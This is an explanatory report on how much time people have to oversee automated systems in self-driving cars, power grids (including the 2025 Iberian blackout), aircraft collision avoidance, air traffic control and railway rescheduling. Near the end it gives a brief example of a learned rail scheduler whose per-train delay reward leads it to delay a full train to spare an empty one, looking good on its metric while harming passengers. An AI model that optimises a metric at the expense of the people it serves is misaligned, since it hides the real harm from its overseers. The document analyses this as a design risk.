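Waymo told Senator Markey that, over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In its published method, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

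The letter gives the percentage but not the number of crashes. If human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over that distance and Waymo had 3, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 98 per cent, because chance has a large effect on such small numbers. Even a 71 per cent reduction would be a large improvement, so the evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer serious-injury crashes is fairly strong.

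The comparison with human drivers uses mileage supplied by Waymo and a method Waymo chose, although the company also reports its crashes to the US road safety regulator, and descriptions of them are public. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. This matters less if the taxis replace ordinary traffic. Remote workers also help the cars, and the companies won't say how often, so the record can't show how safe the software would be alone.

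Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. At Bloomfield and Rushby's rate of a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, average American traffic would have about two in 200 million miles, a distance Waymo has since passed. A fleet as dangerous as average would have roughly a 14 per cent chance of having none over that distance. Because so few are expected, the result also depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

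To be 95 per cent confident of beating that average, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo drove more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate, 300 million miles would take 75 weeks, and the much stricter target discussed earlier would take more than 40 years. Smaller companies have much less evidence. Nuro told the senator that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, but average traffic covers more than 50 times that distance for each fatal crash.

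Crash rates also provide little information about failures that affect a whole fleet. They are averages over miles driven on many days and with many software versions, so a good record doesn't rule out a faulty update that makes hundreds of cars fail on the same morning. Crash counts leave out cars that delay an ambulance without hitting anything, even if the patient dies.

### How the rules treat time

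UN Regulation 157 sets timing rules for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane but still need a driver ready to take over. To hand back control, the car issues a *transition demand*. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before it begins to stop by itself. It may begin sooner after a severe failure, and it must act immediately if a collision is imminent.

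The regulation allows speeds up to 130 km/h and normally limits braking in such a stop to 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so the software has to control the car without help for more than half a kilometre. Ten seconds was enough for the average driver in the takeover experiments described earlier but not for the slowest, so the automatic stop is essential.

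A newer regulation, Regulation 185, covers automated driving more widely, including cars with no driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month later (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the formal notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). As of December 2026, the regulation is therefore not yet in force.

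The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces official meeting reports in which the drafting group explained that the draft relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will therefore have to justify much of their timing themselves. If the car needs a person available to take over, it has to check that the person is ready before handing over control, according to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*. If the person doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a controlled, safer state.

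Countries such as the United States and China can decide whether to adopt a parallel UN text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment to that text under which cars would record images from 7 seconds before a safety-related event to 7 seconds after it. In the Uber crash, that period would have covered every classification in the table, but not the operator's repeated glances away from the road over the preceding minutes.

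The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also has no federal standard for how quickly a remote worker must respond to a car. Senator Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation on remote workers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A car that needs a person in reserve must give them enough time to prepare to take over, and must deal safely with a failure to respond. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but the length of the transition also matters legally, because the person is generally not liable for the car's driving until it ends. Cars with nobody in reserve need a licensed operator. The government planned to put the full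 system into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services before then.

California regulates the slow decisions more directly. State rules require training for remote operators of driverless test cars. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed emergency officials to send a company the boundaries of an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The accompanying regulations also require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. These deadlines apply to the company's response, and a car boxed in at a dark junction may take much longer to move.

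## Electricity grids

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to towns and factories. Its operators have to control three quantities. *Frequency*, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when consumption exceeds generation, and it is nearly the same everywhere on the grid. *Voltage* differs from place to place, so a power station in the north can do little to correct it in the south. The *current* in each line must stay low enough that the line doesn't overheat.

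### Control in layers

When a large power station fails, the turbines in the other stations make up the shortfall with some of their rotational energy, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Controllers at individual plants detect this and raise output in proportion to the fall. This stops the fall within seconds but leaves the frequency below normal. A central computer then sends new output targets to selected plants until the frequency recovers, a process called *automatic generation control*. Operators then start or adjust other plants so the fast reserves are free for the next failure.

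| Typical time | Task | Who or what decides | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 milliseconds, plus the time the breaker needs to open | Disconnecting a short-circuited line | Relay beside the line | Mostly research |
| Up to 30 seconds | Stopping a change in frequency, steadying the voltage | Controllers at each plant | Largely kept out |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Restoring normal frequency | Central computer with conventional software | Largely kept out |
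| 5 to 15 minutes | Matching generation to expected consumption | Market software and operators | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
| 10 to 30 minutes or more | Rerouting current or moving generation to relieve an overloaded line | Operators with simulators | Advice, in early use and on trial |
| Hours to days | Choosing which plants must run | Planners | Forecasts; planning tools in development |

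AI is best established in the slower grid tasks, where operators still have time to correct a bad forecast. For faster tasks, conventional controllers are cheap and engineers can calculate how they will respond, so a learned controller would need to offer a large benefit to justify the extra risk.

European rules require the fastest reserves to be fully active within 30 seconds, and allow 15 minutes for the frequency to recover after a large power station fails. North American rules also allow 15 minutes to rebalance after such a loss. The 30-minute American deadline mentioned earlier applies when operators exceed limits meant to stop a failure from spreading across a whole region. NERC (2008), which writes North America's reliability standards, described two readings of it. Under the looser reading, operators may exceed such a limit in ordinary operation if they get back below it within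 30 minutes, so the grid could spend half an hour in a state where a single failure might black out a region. Under the stricter reading, they may exceed it only after a failure. The regulator FERC was concerned that the standard could be read both ways, and its 2008 order took the stricter view.

Some remedies also need help from other organisations. NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires transmission operators to help others in their area on request, if they can and the requester has already started comparable emergency procedures. Because help begins with a request, this arrangement suits problems that develop over minutes.

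Many overloads develop over minutes. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a broken wire that put a 400-kilovolt line out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and overloads began to grow elsewhere. In Spain and Portugal ten weeks earlier, the decisive events took seconds.

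### Why voltage can run away

Besides the power that consumers use, alternating current carries *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). The amount it produces is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs and raises the voltage.

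Conventional power stations can counter rising voltage smoothly and continuously. Operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, but each reactor is either on or off. Wind and solar plants can technically control voltage too, but Spain's rules at the time required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, so when clouds or market prices reduced its output, the voltage around it rose.

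### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout cut off more than 50 million people, in some parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts published ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* in March 2026. The clock times below come from that report and from the longer account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The description of the night and morning comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute.

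| Time | Event | Who or what could still act (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Night before | A generator meant to control voltage in the south-west becomes unavailable | People, with hours to schedule another |
| 10:30 to 11:15 | Voltage swings widely and some large consumers lose their connection | People, with more than an hour to start extra plants |
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly within Iberia | People, within minutes |
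| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia oscillates against eastern Europe | People, within minutes |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | The oscillations fade; voltage settles below 420 kilovolts | People, if they recognise the danger |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | Automatic equipment; a person only with a remedy ready |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation | Automatic equipment |
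| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect across several regions | Automatic equipment |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic equipment, which fails to stop the collapse |
| 12:33:21 to 12:33:24 | The last links to France disconnect and the grid collapses | Nobody; restoration begins |

The operators responded to the oscillations with an agreed protocol. They reconnected lines to strengthen the network and cut exports to France, by 800 megawatts the first time and 500 the second, according to Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. They also set a direct-current link to France to carry constant power. The oscillations died down, but the lines now carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected reactors when the voltage dipped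 during the oscillations. They reconnected some of them, and at 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

In the next minute, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed correspondingly less reactive power. Some smaller plants and rooftop solar systems switched themselves off. As the voltage rose, protective equipment disconnected the transformer near Granada, and the generators behind it stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants.

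With so much generation gone, the frequency fell as well. Automatic equipment then disconnected consumers, the usual remedy for a shortage of generation. But consumers also absorb reactive power, and Bialek points out that disconnecting them raised the voltage again and caused more plants to switch off. The direct-current link was still exporting power from Spain under its constant-power setting and was the last to disconnect.

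The emergency equipment worked as designed and met its requirements. But the hazard analysis failed, because the designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation rather than for excessive voltage.

### Seconds, minutes and years

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the disconnection near Granada. They had to switch the remaining reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E concluded that they could not have connected them in time. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on this network, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and Bialek notes that the transmission voltage was still below 435 when the transformer and the first large plants disconnected. Some plants had protection settings lower than the rules required. An operator watching for a breach of the 435-kilovolt limit would therefore have had no warning before the cascade began.

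European incident rules count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, so the episode that caused the blackout did not formally count as a voltage violation.

Conventional automation can act within such a period. EPRI reports that the French operator switches about half of its reactors and similar devices automatically. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. The Iberian panel recommended automatic switching for reactors and wanted wind and solar plants to respond to voltage wherever possible. Its simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.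 More *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe.

Preparation probably mattered more than anything people could have done after 12:32. According to EPRI, the Spanish operator did not replace the generator that became unavailable the night before. This left fewer large voltage-controlling generators in service than on any other day recorded that year. Six days earlier, the voltage in the south-west had risen by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, so rapid changes were a known risk. Hydroelectric plants, which start quickly, were available on the day, but EPRI found no public explanation of why operators did not use them.

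Some of the preparation should have happened long before the blackout, and software in the control room could not have made up for the delay. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish operator had already identified the need for wind and solar plants to control voltage and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

The parties disagree about responsibility. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, maintained that its reactors worked correctly and could not replace the continuous control that power stations were required to provide. EPRI's review puts more weight on the operator's planning and switching, but Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for it. The expert panel found weaknesses on both sides. Several conventional generators had provided too little voltage control, and the operator's reactors had to be switched manually.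 In April 2026 Spain's competition authority began investigating both the operator and power companies.

None of this shows that AI would have prevented the blackout. A better controller would still have needed reactors it could switch and plants that responded to voltage. It would also have needed accurate data, but operators could not see most small solar systems. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most plants in one group of late disconnections had switched off. A program trained in a simulator that left out these disconnections would have learned to control a grid that behaved differently from the real one.

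The case for faster analysis before an emergency is stronger. In one ten-minute period that day, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected 5 lines and changed 2 settings on direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. EPRI explains that control-room tools for finding the next danger typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, so their results can be out of date after a burst of switching. A model trained to approximate the simulator might give an answer after each action, but it would reproduce the simulator's mistakes. These can be serious. Before a 2023 blackout in Brazil, the operator was unaware of the risk it was running because models of wind and solar equipment were inaccurate.

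Better information is not always enough. Recorded telephone calls indicate that the Spanish operators knew the south was short of plants that could control voltage. They mentioned the market's cost ranking as an obstacle to getting more. An AI assistant that recommended starting an expensive plant would have helped only if the operators believed they had the authority to start it.

### AI for overloaded lines

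Control-room operators usually have time to consider advice when relieving an overloaded line, and researchers have worked on the problem for years. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of contests called *Learning to Run a Power Network*. Contestants wrote programs to run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. To keep the grid from collapsing, the programs could switch lines, change the output of power stations or rearrange the connections inside a substation.

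Rearranging connections costs little because it burns no extra fuel, but there are many possible arrangements. There are 512 ways to divide a total of ten lines and generators between a substation's two busbars, the conductors they connect to. Two such substations have 262,144 combinations. Successful programs often learned a short list of promising actions and simulated those before choosing one. Later contests added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and rewarded programs for alerting a human operator before trouble arose.

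These contests showed that learned programs could manage congestion in simulation. They did not test fast voltage control, because they ran in five-minute steps and the whole Iberian collapse took only 84 seconds, from 12:32:00 to 12:33:24.

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing assistants for people who run grids, railways and airspace. Mussi and colleagues describe the design of the grid assistant. At present, engineers think of possible remedies themselves and check them in a simulator. The assistant would recommend actions, taking into account forecasts, planned maintenance and available switches, and learn from the operators' responses. It would have to consider both current overloads and those that would occur if another line failed. It would also have to respect the deadline for deciding on each remedy.

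The operator would also have to weigh how much damage an overload could do against how likely the overload is. Moving generation to prevent an unlikely overload costs money, while waiting may rule out the cheaper remedies. Learning from operators' choices could help the assistant make this trade-off, but it could also pick up their bad habits. If operators routinely avoid expensive plants, as they may have done in Spain, an assistant that copies them will stop suggesting those plants.

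Mussi and colleagues' paper sets out requirements and research questions, so it is not evidence that operators make better decisions with the assistant. They acknowledge that there are still few real examples of systems in which people and AI learn from each other. A convincing trial would give operators the same cases with and without the assistant, include cases where its advice is wrong, and count decisions that come too late as failures. The GridOptions tool described earlier has at least been used in a control room, but that alone doesn't show that it improves decisions.

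Eric Veith's group at the University of Oldenburg wants AI to deal with emergencies as well. In *Putting smart agents through their paces*, Veith describes a program that learns to stabilise a simulated grid while a second program attacks it. The attacker can imitate a cyberattack, extreme weather or a sudden surge in demand. Training from scratch takes several million simulation steps. The group then converts the learned strategy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sensor readings that engineers can inspect.

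This lets engineers find rules that make no sense, such as one based on a coincidence in the training data. It can't show that the simulated grid behaves like the real one. Veith thinks tests on a real grid are hardly feasible at present, and the group is discussing other uses, such as crisis prevention.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which promotes AI for science, also supports grid projects. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that it funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and help operators in real time. Arizona State University received an award for a tool that would speed up planning for different scenarios (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). The programme reached 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces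 New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), but that total covers every field of science and does not measure how well the grid tools work.

Reliability bodies have so far emphasized conventional equipment more than AI, at least after the Iberian blackout. The panel's recommendations, as listed by Power Magazine, include automatic reactors, better monitoring of oscillations, joint drills and checks of protection settings, but not the use of AI.

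### What operators think

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire answered by 15 people who operate Nordic grids. They said that more variable generation requires more active balancing. They saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of earlier experience with too many tools and with outdated systems.

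Fifteen answers can reveal concerns that designers should investigate, but they are too few to show how common those concerns are. If 12 of 15 people agreed with a statement, the share among all operators could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent, even if the 15 were a random sample. Nordic operators may also differ from those elsewhere. The study's questions were about attitudes to automation, and the answers don't show whether people would notice a mistake by an AI assistant.

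The complaint about too many tools fits what happens in emergencies. Veith describes control-room screens lighting up "like a Christmas tree" during a major disturbance. A new assistant with its own screen and alarms could make this worse. An assistant that replaced some existing displays would be more useful.

EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for operators to train on simulators or hold a standard certificate, and that many training simulators can't reproduce the fast behaviour of modern grids. Operators may therefore have little experience of situations where they would need to overrule an AI.

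### Millions of small devices

Small shifts in when electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries use electricity can help balance a grid, and together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations. But the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* explains that a central computer can't practically direct millions of these devices, because the calculations and communications would be too demanding.

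SAGEflex, part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, studies a decentralised alternative called *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn by trial and error and each one's results depend partly on what the others do. The Oxford team says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators and the companies that pool small devices from adopting such methods. The project aims to give them enough confidence to do so, but its description includes no results yet.

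One way to limit the risk is to separate the learned decision from the physical limit. Mathur describes car chargers that adjust their own rate within bounds set by the electricity company. Suppose a street has 100 kilowatts to spare and 20 chargers that can each draw 7 kilowatts, or 140 in total. A fixed cap of 5 kilowatts each guarantees that they stay within 100, however badly the learned controllers perform. When only five cars are charging, the cap slows them unnecessarily, since each could safely draw 7 kilowatts. A central computer could raise the cap for them, but the street's safety would then depend on the computer lowering it again when more cars arrived, or on the chargers returning to 5 kilowatts whenever they lost contact.

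Controllers can also disrupt a whole country's grid by reacting in the same way at the same time. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of its fastest reserve ready for a sudden loss of generation. About 430,000 cars that began charging at 7 kilowatts in the same second would use all of it. A low price that starts on the hour could cause such a jump in demand even if every controller worked perfectly. Markets already cause smaller jumps, and EPRI links changes in trading schedules at the top of the hour to past oscillations in Spain. If the chargers started at random times over ten minutes instead, demand would rise by about 5 megawatts a second, and slower reserves could help cover it.

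Random delays are unsuitable when devices have to stop a fall in frequency within seconds. It then helps if all the devices react in the same direction, provided each reacts in proportion to the fall. It is more dangerous if they all switch at the same threshold. Germany once required small solar systems to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. As more were installed, a modest rise in frequency could have removed as much generation at once as several large power stations produce, and from 2012 Germany had to change the settings on several hundred thousand systems.

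A controller that responds proportionally and works well alone may still make the grid unstable when 100,000 copies respond to the same measurement, because their corrections combine and arrive after the same delay. Learned controllers from one manufacturer would probably also share training data and updates, and therefore mistakes. Veith's team found a small example on a street in Vienna, where many residents charged their electric cars at about the same time after coming home. The attacking program quickly learned to use this pattern against the simulated grid. Testing one charger would not have revealed the weakness, so engineers need to simulate whole fleets, including a faulty update that reaches every device, before allowing more devices to connect.

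## Aircraft, air traffic, railways and financial markets

Like a power grid, an aircraft in flight has to keep running while people decide what to do, whereas a train can usually stop and an exchange can suspend trading. Engineers and regulators have therefore developed different safeguards. An automatic system in a fighter jet intervenes at the last moment, air traffic controllers act minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart, railways stop trains, and exchanges pause trading to give people time to think. Conventional automation makes most of the fastest decisions in these fields. Learned AI mostly advises on slower decisions or is still being tested, though some trading firms use it to choose their trades.

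### Pulling up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA. The system flies the aircraft away from the ground by itself, because an alarm doesn't help an unconscious pilot.

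The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously predicts the path an aircraft would follow in an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. This is run-time assurance, except that the system monitors a person instead of an AI. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system contains no machine learning.

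The ground collision avoidance system's designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Doing no harm ranks above preventing collisions because a pull-up might send the aircraft into the ground if the computer can't trust its orientation sensors, so the system switches itself off in that case. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains why not interfering also ranks above preventing collisions: pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting normal flying, which leaves them unprotected. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought that a single mistake would make pilots turn it off.

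To avoid interfering, the system acts only after the point at which a pilot would have acted. It can wait that long only if its escape manoeuvre is powerful. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. A 5g pull-up uses about 210 metres of height. A 2g pull-up uses more than 800 metres, so it has to begin about 5 seconds earlier, when a pilot might still be diving on purpose.

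Air Force test crews regard a dive as routine if they have more than 8 seconds left to start a recovery, and as high-risk below 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These figures come from LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US aviation regulator on bringing the technology to small civil aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki consider it acceptable for the automatic system to intervene with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civilian pilot is disoriented.

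Civil autopilots usually command less than 2g, but slower aircraft can turn tightly, so a civil version can consider several escape paths, such as a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. FAA VAIL Project describes a rule called "last man standing": the system waits until it has flagged a likely collision on every path, then flies the one it flagged last.

LeClair and colleagues tested a civil version on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The system avoided the terrain when they recreated real crashes, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software. They doubt that flight tests or simulator sessions alone can establish how often such a system fails, and want large numbers of randomly varied simulations as well.

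They also argue that the system only has to succeed more often than an average pilot would with the same time left, because a crash is already likely when it intervenes. They want a stricter standard for errors that endanger a safe flight. For small single-engine aircraft, the existing guidance they apply allows fewer than one hazardous failure per 100,000 flight hours. American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, so a system that barely met the limit could produce hazardous failures about as often as fatal accidents already happened. Most of these failures need not kill anyone, provided an alert pilot overrides the system in time.

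Lockheed Martin credits the military system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and started to pull up as the student came round. Hobbs and Li gave the same totals in 2023, and a Lockheed Martin executive repeated them as minimums in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The totals leave out unnecessary pull-ups and flights on which the system had switched itself off, so they are evidence that the system saves lives but don't measure how often it fails.

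*FAA VAIL Project* states that F-16s had no crashes of this kind in the first eight years after installation, which can apply only to aircraft with the system. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot died in Michigan after becoming disoriented, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* (2021) lists degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor. Whatever equipment that aircraft carried, a poor position fix could make a system designed to be cautious switch itself off when a disoriented pilot needs it.

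Learned AI is at an earlier stage in fighter jets. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the American military is flying F-16s modified so that AI can control them while people supervise.

### Advice that a pilot has seconds to follow

Airliners carry a different conventional system, TCAS, to avoid each other. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates when each will be closest, and tells the pilot to climb or descend. According to LeClair and colleagues, the standard is for the instruction to come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the design assumes the pilot responds within 5 seconds.

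An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second. If the instruction comes 15 seconds ahead and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the aircraft can gain at most 250 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds, perhaps to ask the controller a question, it can gain only 125 feet. Some newer autopilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, which removes most of this delay.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the conflict alerts on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision, but their calls to Zurich did not get through.

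The Zurich controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the computer on the Tupolev told its crew to climb, and the one on the Boeing told its crew to descend. The controller didn't know this and repeated the instruction to the Tupolev. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed the computer, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

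The controller's plan would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the computers' plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed its computer. German investigators criticised the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the computer's instruction, but they also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then clarified that pilots must follow the computer even if a controller tells them the opposite. Later TCAS software is better at reversing its instruction when the other aircraft does not follow the plan.

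If a person and a machine can both give urgent orders, the designer has to decide beforehand which has priority, because the recipient can't settle it in 36 seconds. The person giving orders also needs to know when the machine has taken over. When a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must now stop directing that aircraft until the encounter is over, but the radio report may come late.

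### Separating aircraft minutes ahead

Controllers try to prevent these emergencies by keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, the usual limits at cruising altitude over land. A conventional program projects each aircraft's path and typically warns controllers about two minutes before two aircraft would breach these limits.

The earlier an aircraft turns to avoid a conflict, the less it has to turn. An airliner at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so it must turn by about 18 degrees to end up 5 miles to the side of its original path. With ten minutes, a turn of less than 4 degrees is enough. But predictions get less accurate the further ahead they are made. If the wind forecast is wrong by 10 knots, the aircraft's predicted position will be off by 1.7 miles after ten minutes, so a tool that predicts further ahead will also warn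 about conflicts that would never have happened.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tests AI agents in a detailed simulation of English airspace. Its researchers have based an assessment on the simulator exercises that trainee controllers take, with human instructors judging the AI's decisions. This is more demanding than counting how often simulated aircraft come too close, because instructors can also object to a plan that is safe but confusing for pilots. The assessment still leaves out much of the job, and human trainees must also show that they can handle live traffic under supervision before they qualify.

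Airspace planning allows more time. Supervisors divide the sky into sectors, each with its own controllers, and split busy sectors or merge quiet ones. Mussi and colleagues explain that supervisors have no integrated decision-support tool for this and rely on information scattered across several systems. They propose an AI system that predicts when sectors will need changing and learns from supervisors' reactions to its suggestions. It could ask for approval of each plan, or carry plans out automatically and let people revise them afterwards. Automatic changes would save time when a controller falls ill, but they can't replace the missing controller, and new boundaries require controllers to hand aircraft over to each other.

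Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control to illustrate how their layers of oversight could work together. In their example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, detects conflicts and suggests new paths. Controllers can accept, change or reject each suggestion, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or temporarily disable a function. They do this as part of directing traffic, so no one has the separate job of overseeing the AI.

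Engineers and experienced controllers work more slowly, using records of the AI's intermediate calculations. If the AI uses a faulty wind estimate, one controller might reject an odd suggestion and forget it, but the pattern would show in the records from six sectors. Compliance staff check that this work meets the regulations, and can demand changes or suspend the system.

This arrangement fits the different time limits, but the example is a completed planning template, not a trial, so it doesn't show that the layers catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn that the arrangement could fail because controllers may be too busy to check the AI, or because controllers and supervisors may each assume that the other is responsible. Both problems are most likely in heavy traffic, when a wrong suggestion is also most dangerous.

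### Stopping trains and rescheduling them

Railways can give software more freedom because a conventional system, the *interlocking*, already guards the fastest decisions. It lets a signal show green only if the track ahead is clear, the points are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. If a rescheduling program sends two trains towards the same junction, the interlocking holds one at a red signal, so the mistake causes a delay rather than a collision. But an ordinary interlocking may not check whether a train is too tall for a tunnel or needs overhead wires that a line doesn't have, so the rescheduling software has to check these things separately.

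Stopping also takes time. A train travelling at 200 km/h that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 80 seconds and 2.2 kilometres to stop. The delay then spreads to other trains. Suppose trains run every 3 minutes on a line that can take one every 2 minutes, and one train stops for 10 minutes. The next train is 9 minutes late, the one after it 8, and so on, and the total delay across all the trains is 55 minutes. If the line can take a train only every 2.5 minutes, the total is 105 minutes.

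Long stops can become dangerous too. In March 2018, passengers climbed out of trains stranded near Lewisham in London, onto tracks with an electrified rail. Stopping in a tunnel is a poor choice if the train is on fire. For most faults, a stationary train is safe for minutes, but dispatchers still have to get it moving or evacuate the passengers.

Mussi and colleagues describe two ways of using AI to reschedule trains. In the fully automatic version, software detects a problem, chooses a new speed, route or platform for each affected train, and carries out the plan. Supervisors review the results and adjust settings, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the software acts. In the joint version, dispatchers and software both propose solutions and check each other's.

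When the software and a dispatcher decide together, the dispatcher can add information that the software lacks, such as that a platform is dangerously crowded, but the decision takes longer. If the software needs 1 minute to produce a plan and the dispatcher needs 5 minutes to review it, a train at 120 km/h has travelled 12 kilometres and may have passed the junction where it should have turned off. The software therefore has to recheck the plan before carrying it out. The paper doesn't measure whether joint decisions or full automation causes fewer delays. Full automation probably suits small, frequent disruptions, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, while a blocked main line justifies a dispatcher's time.

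*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program can learn such decisions in a railway simulator called Flatland. At each step, the program observes the network, takes an action and receives a reward. It searches for the strategy with the highest expected total reward, so the choice of reward is crucial. If it loses one point per minute of delay per train, it will delay a train with 800 passengers by 3 minutes to spare an empty train a 4-minute delay. The average delay per train would look good and every signal would work correctly, despite the added delay for passengers.

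### Making time in financial markets

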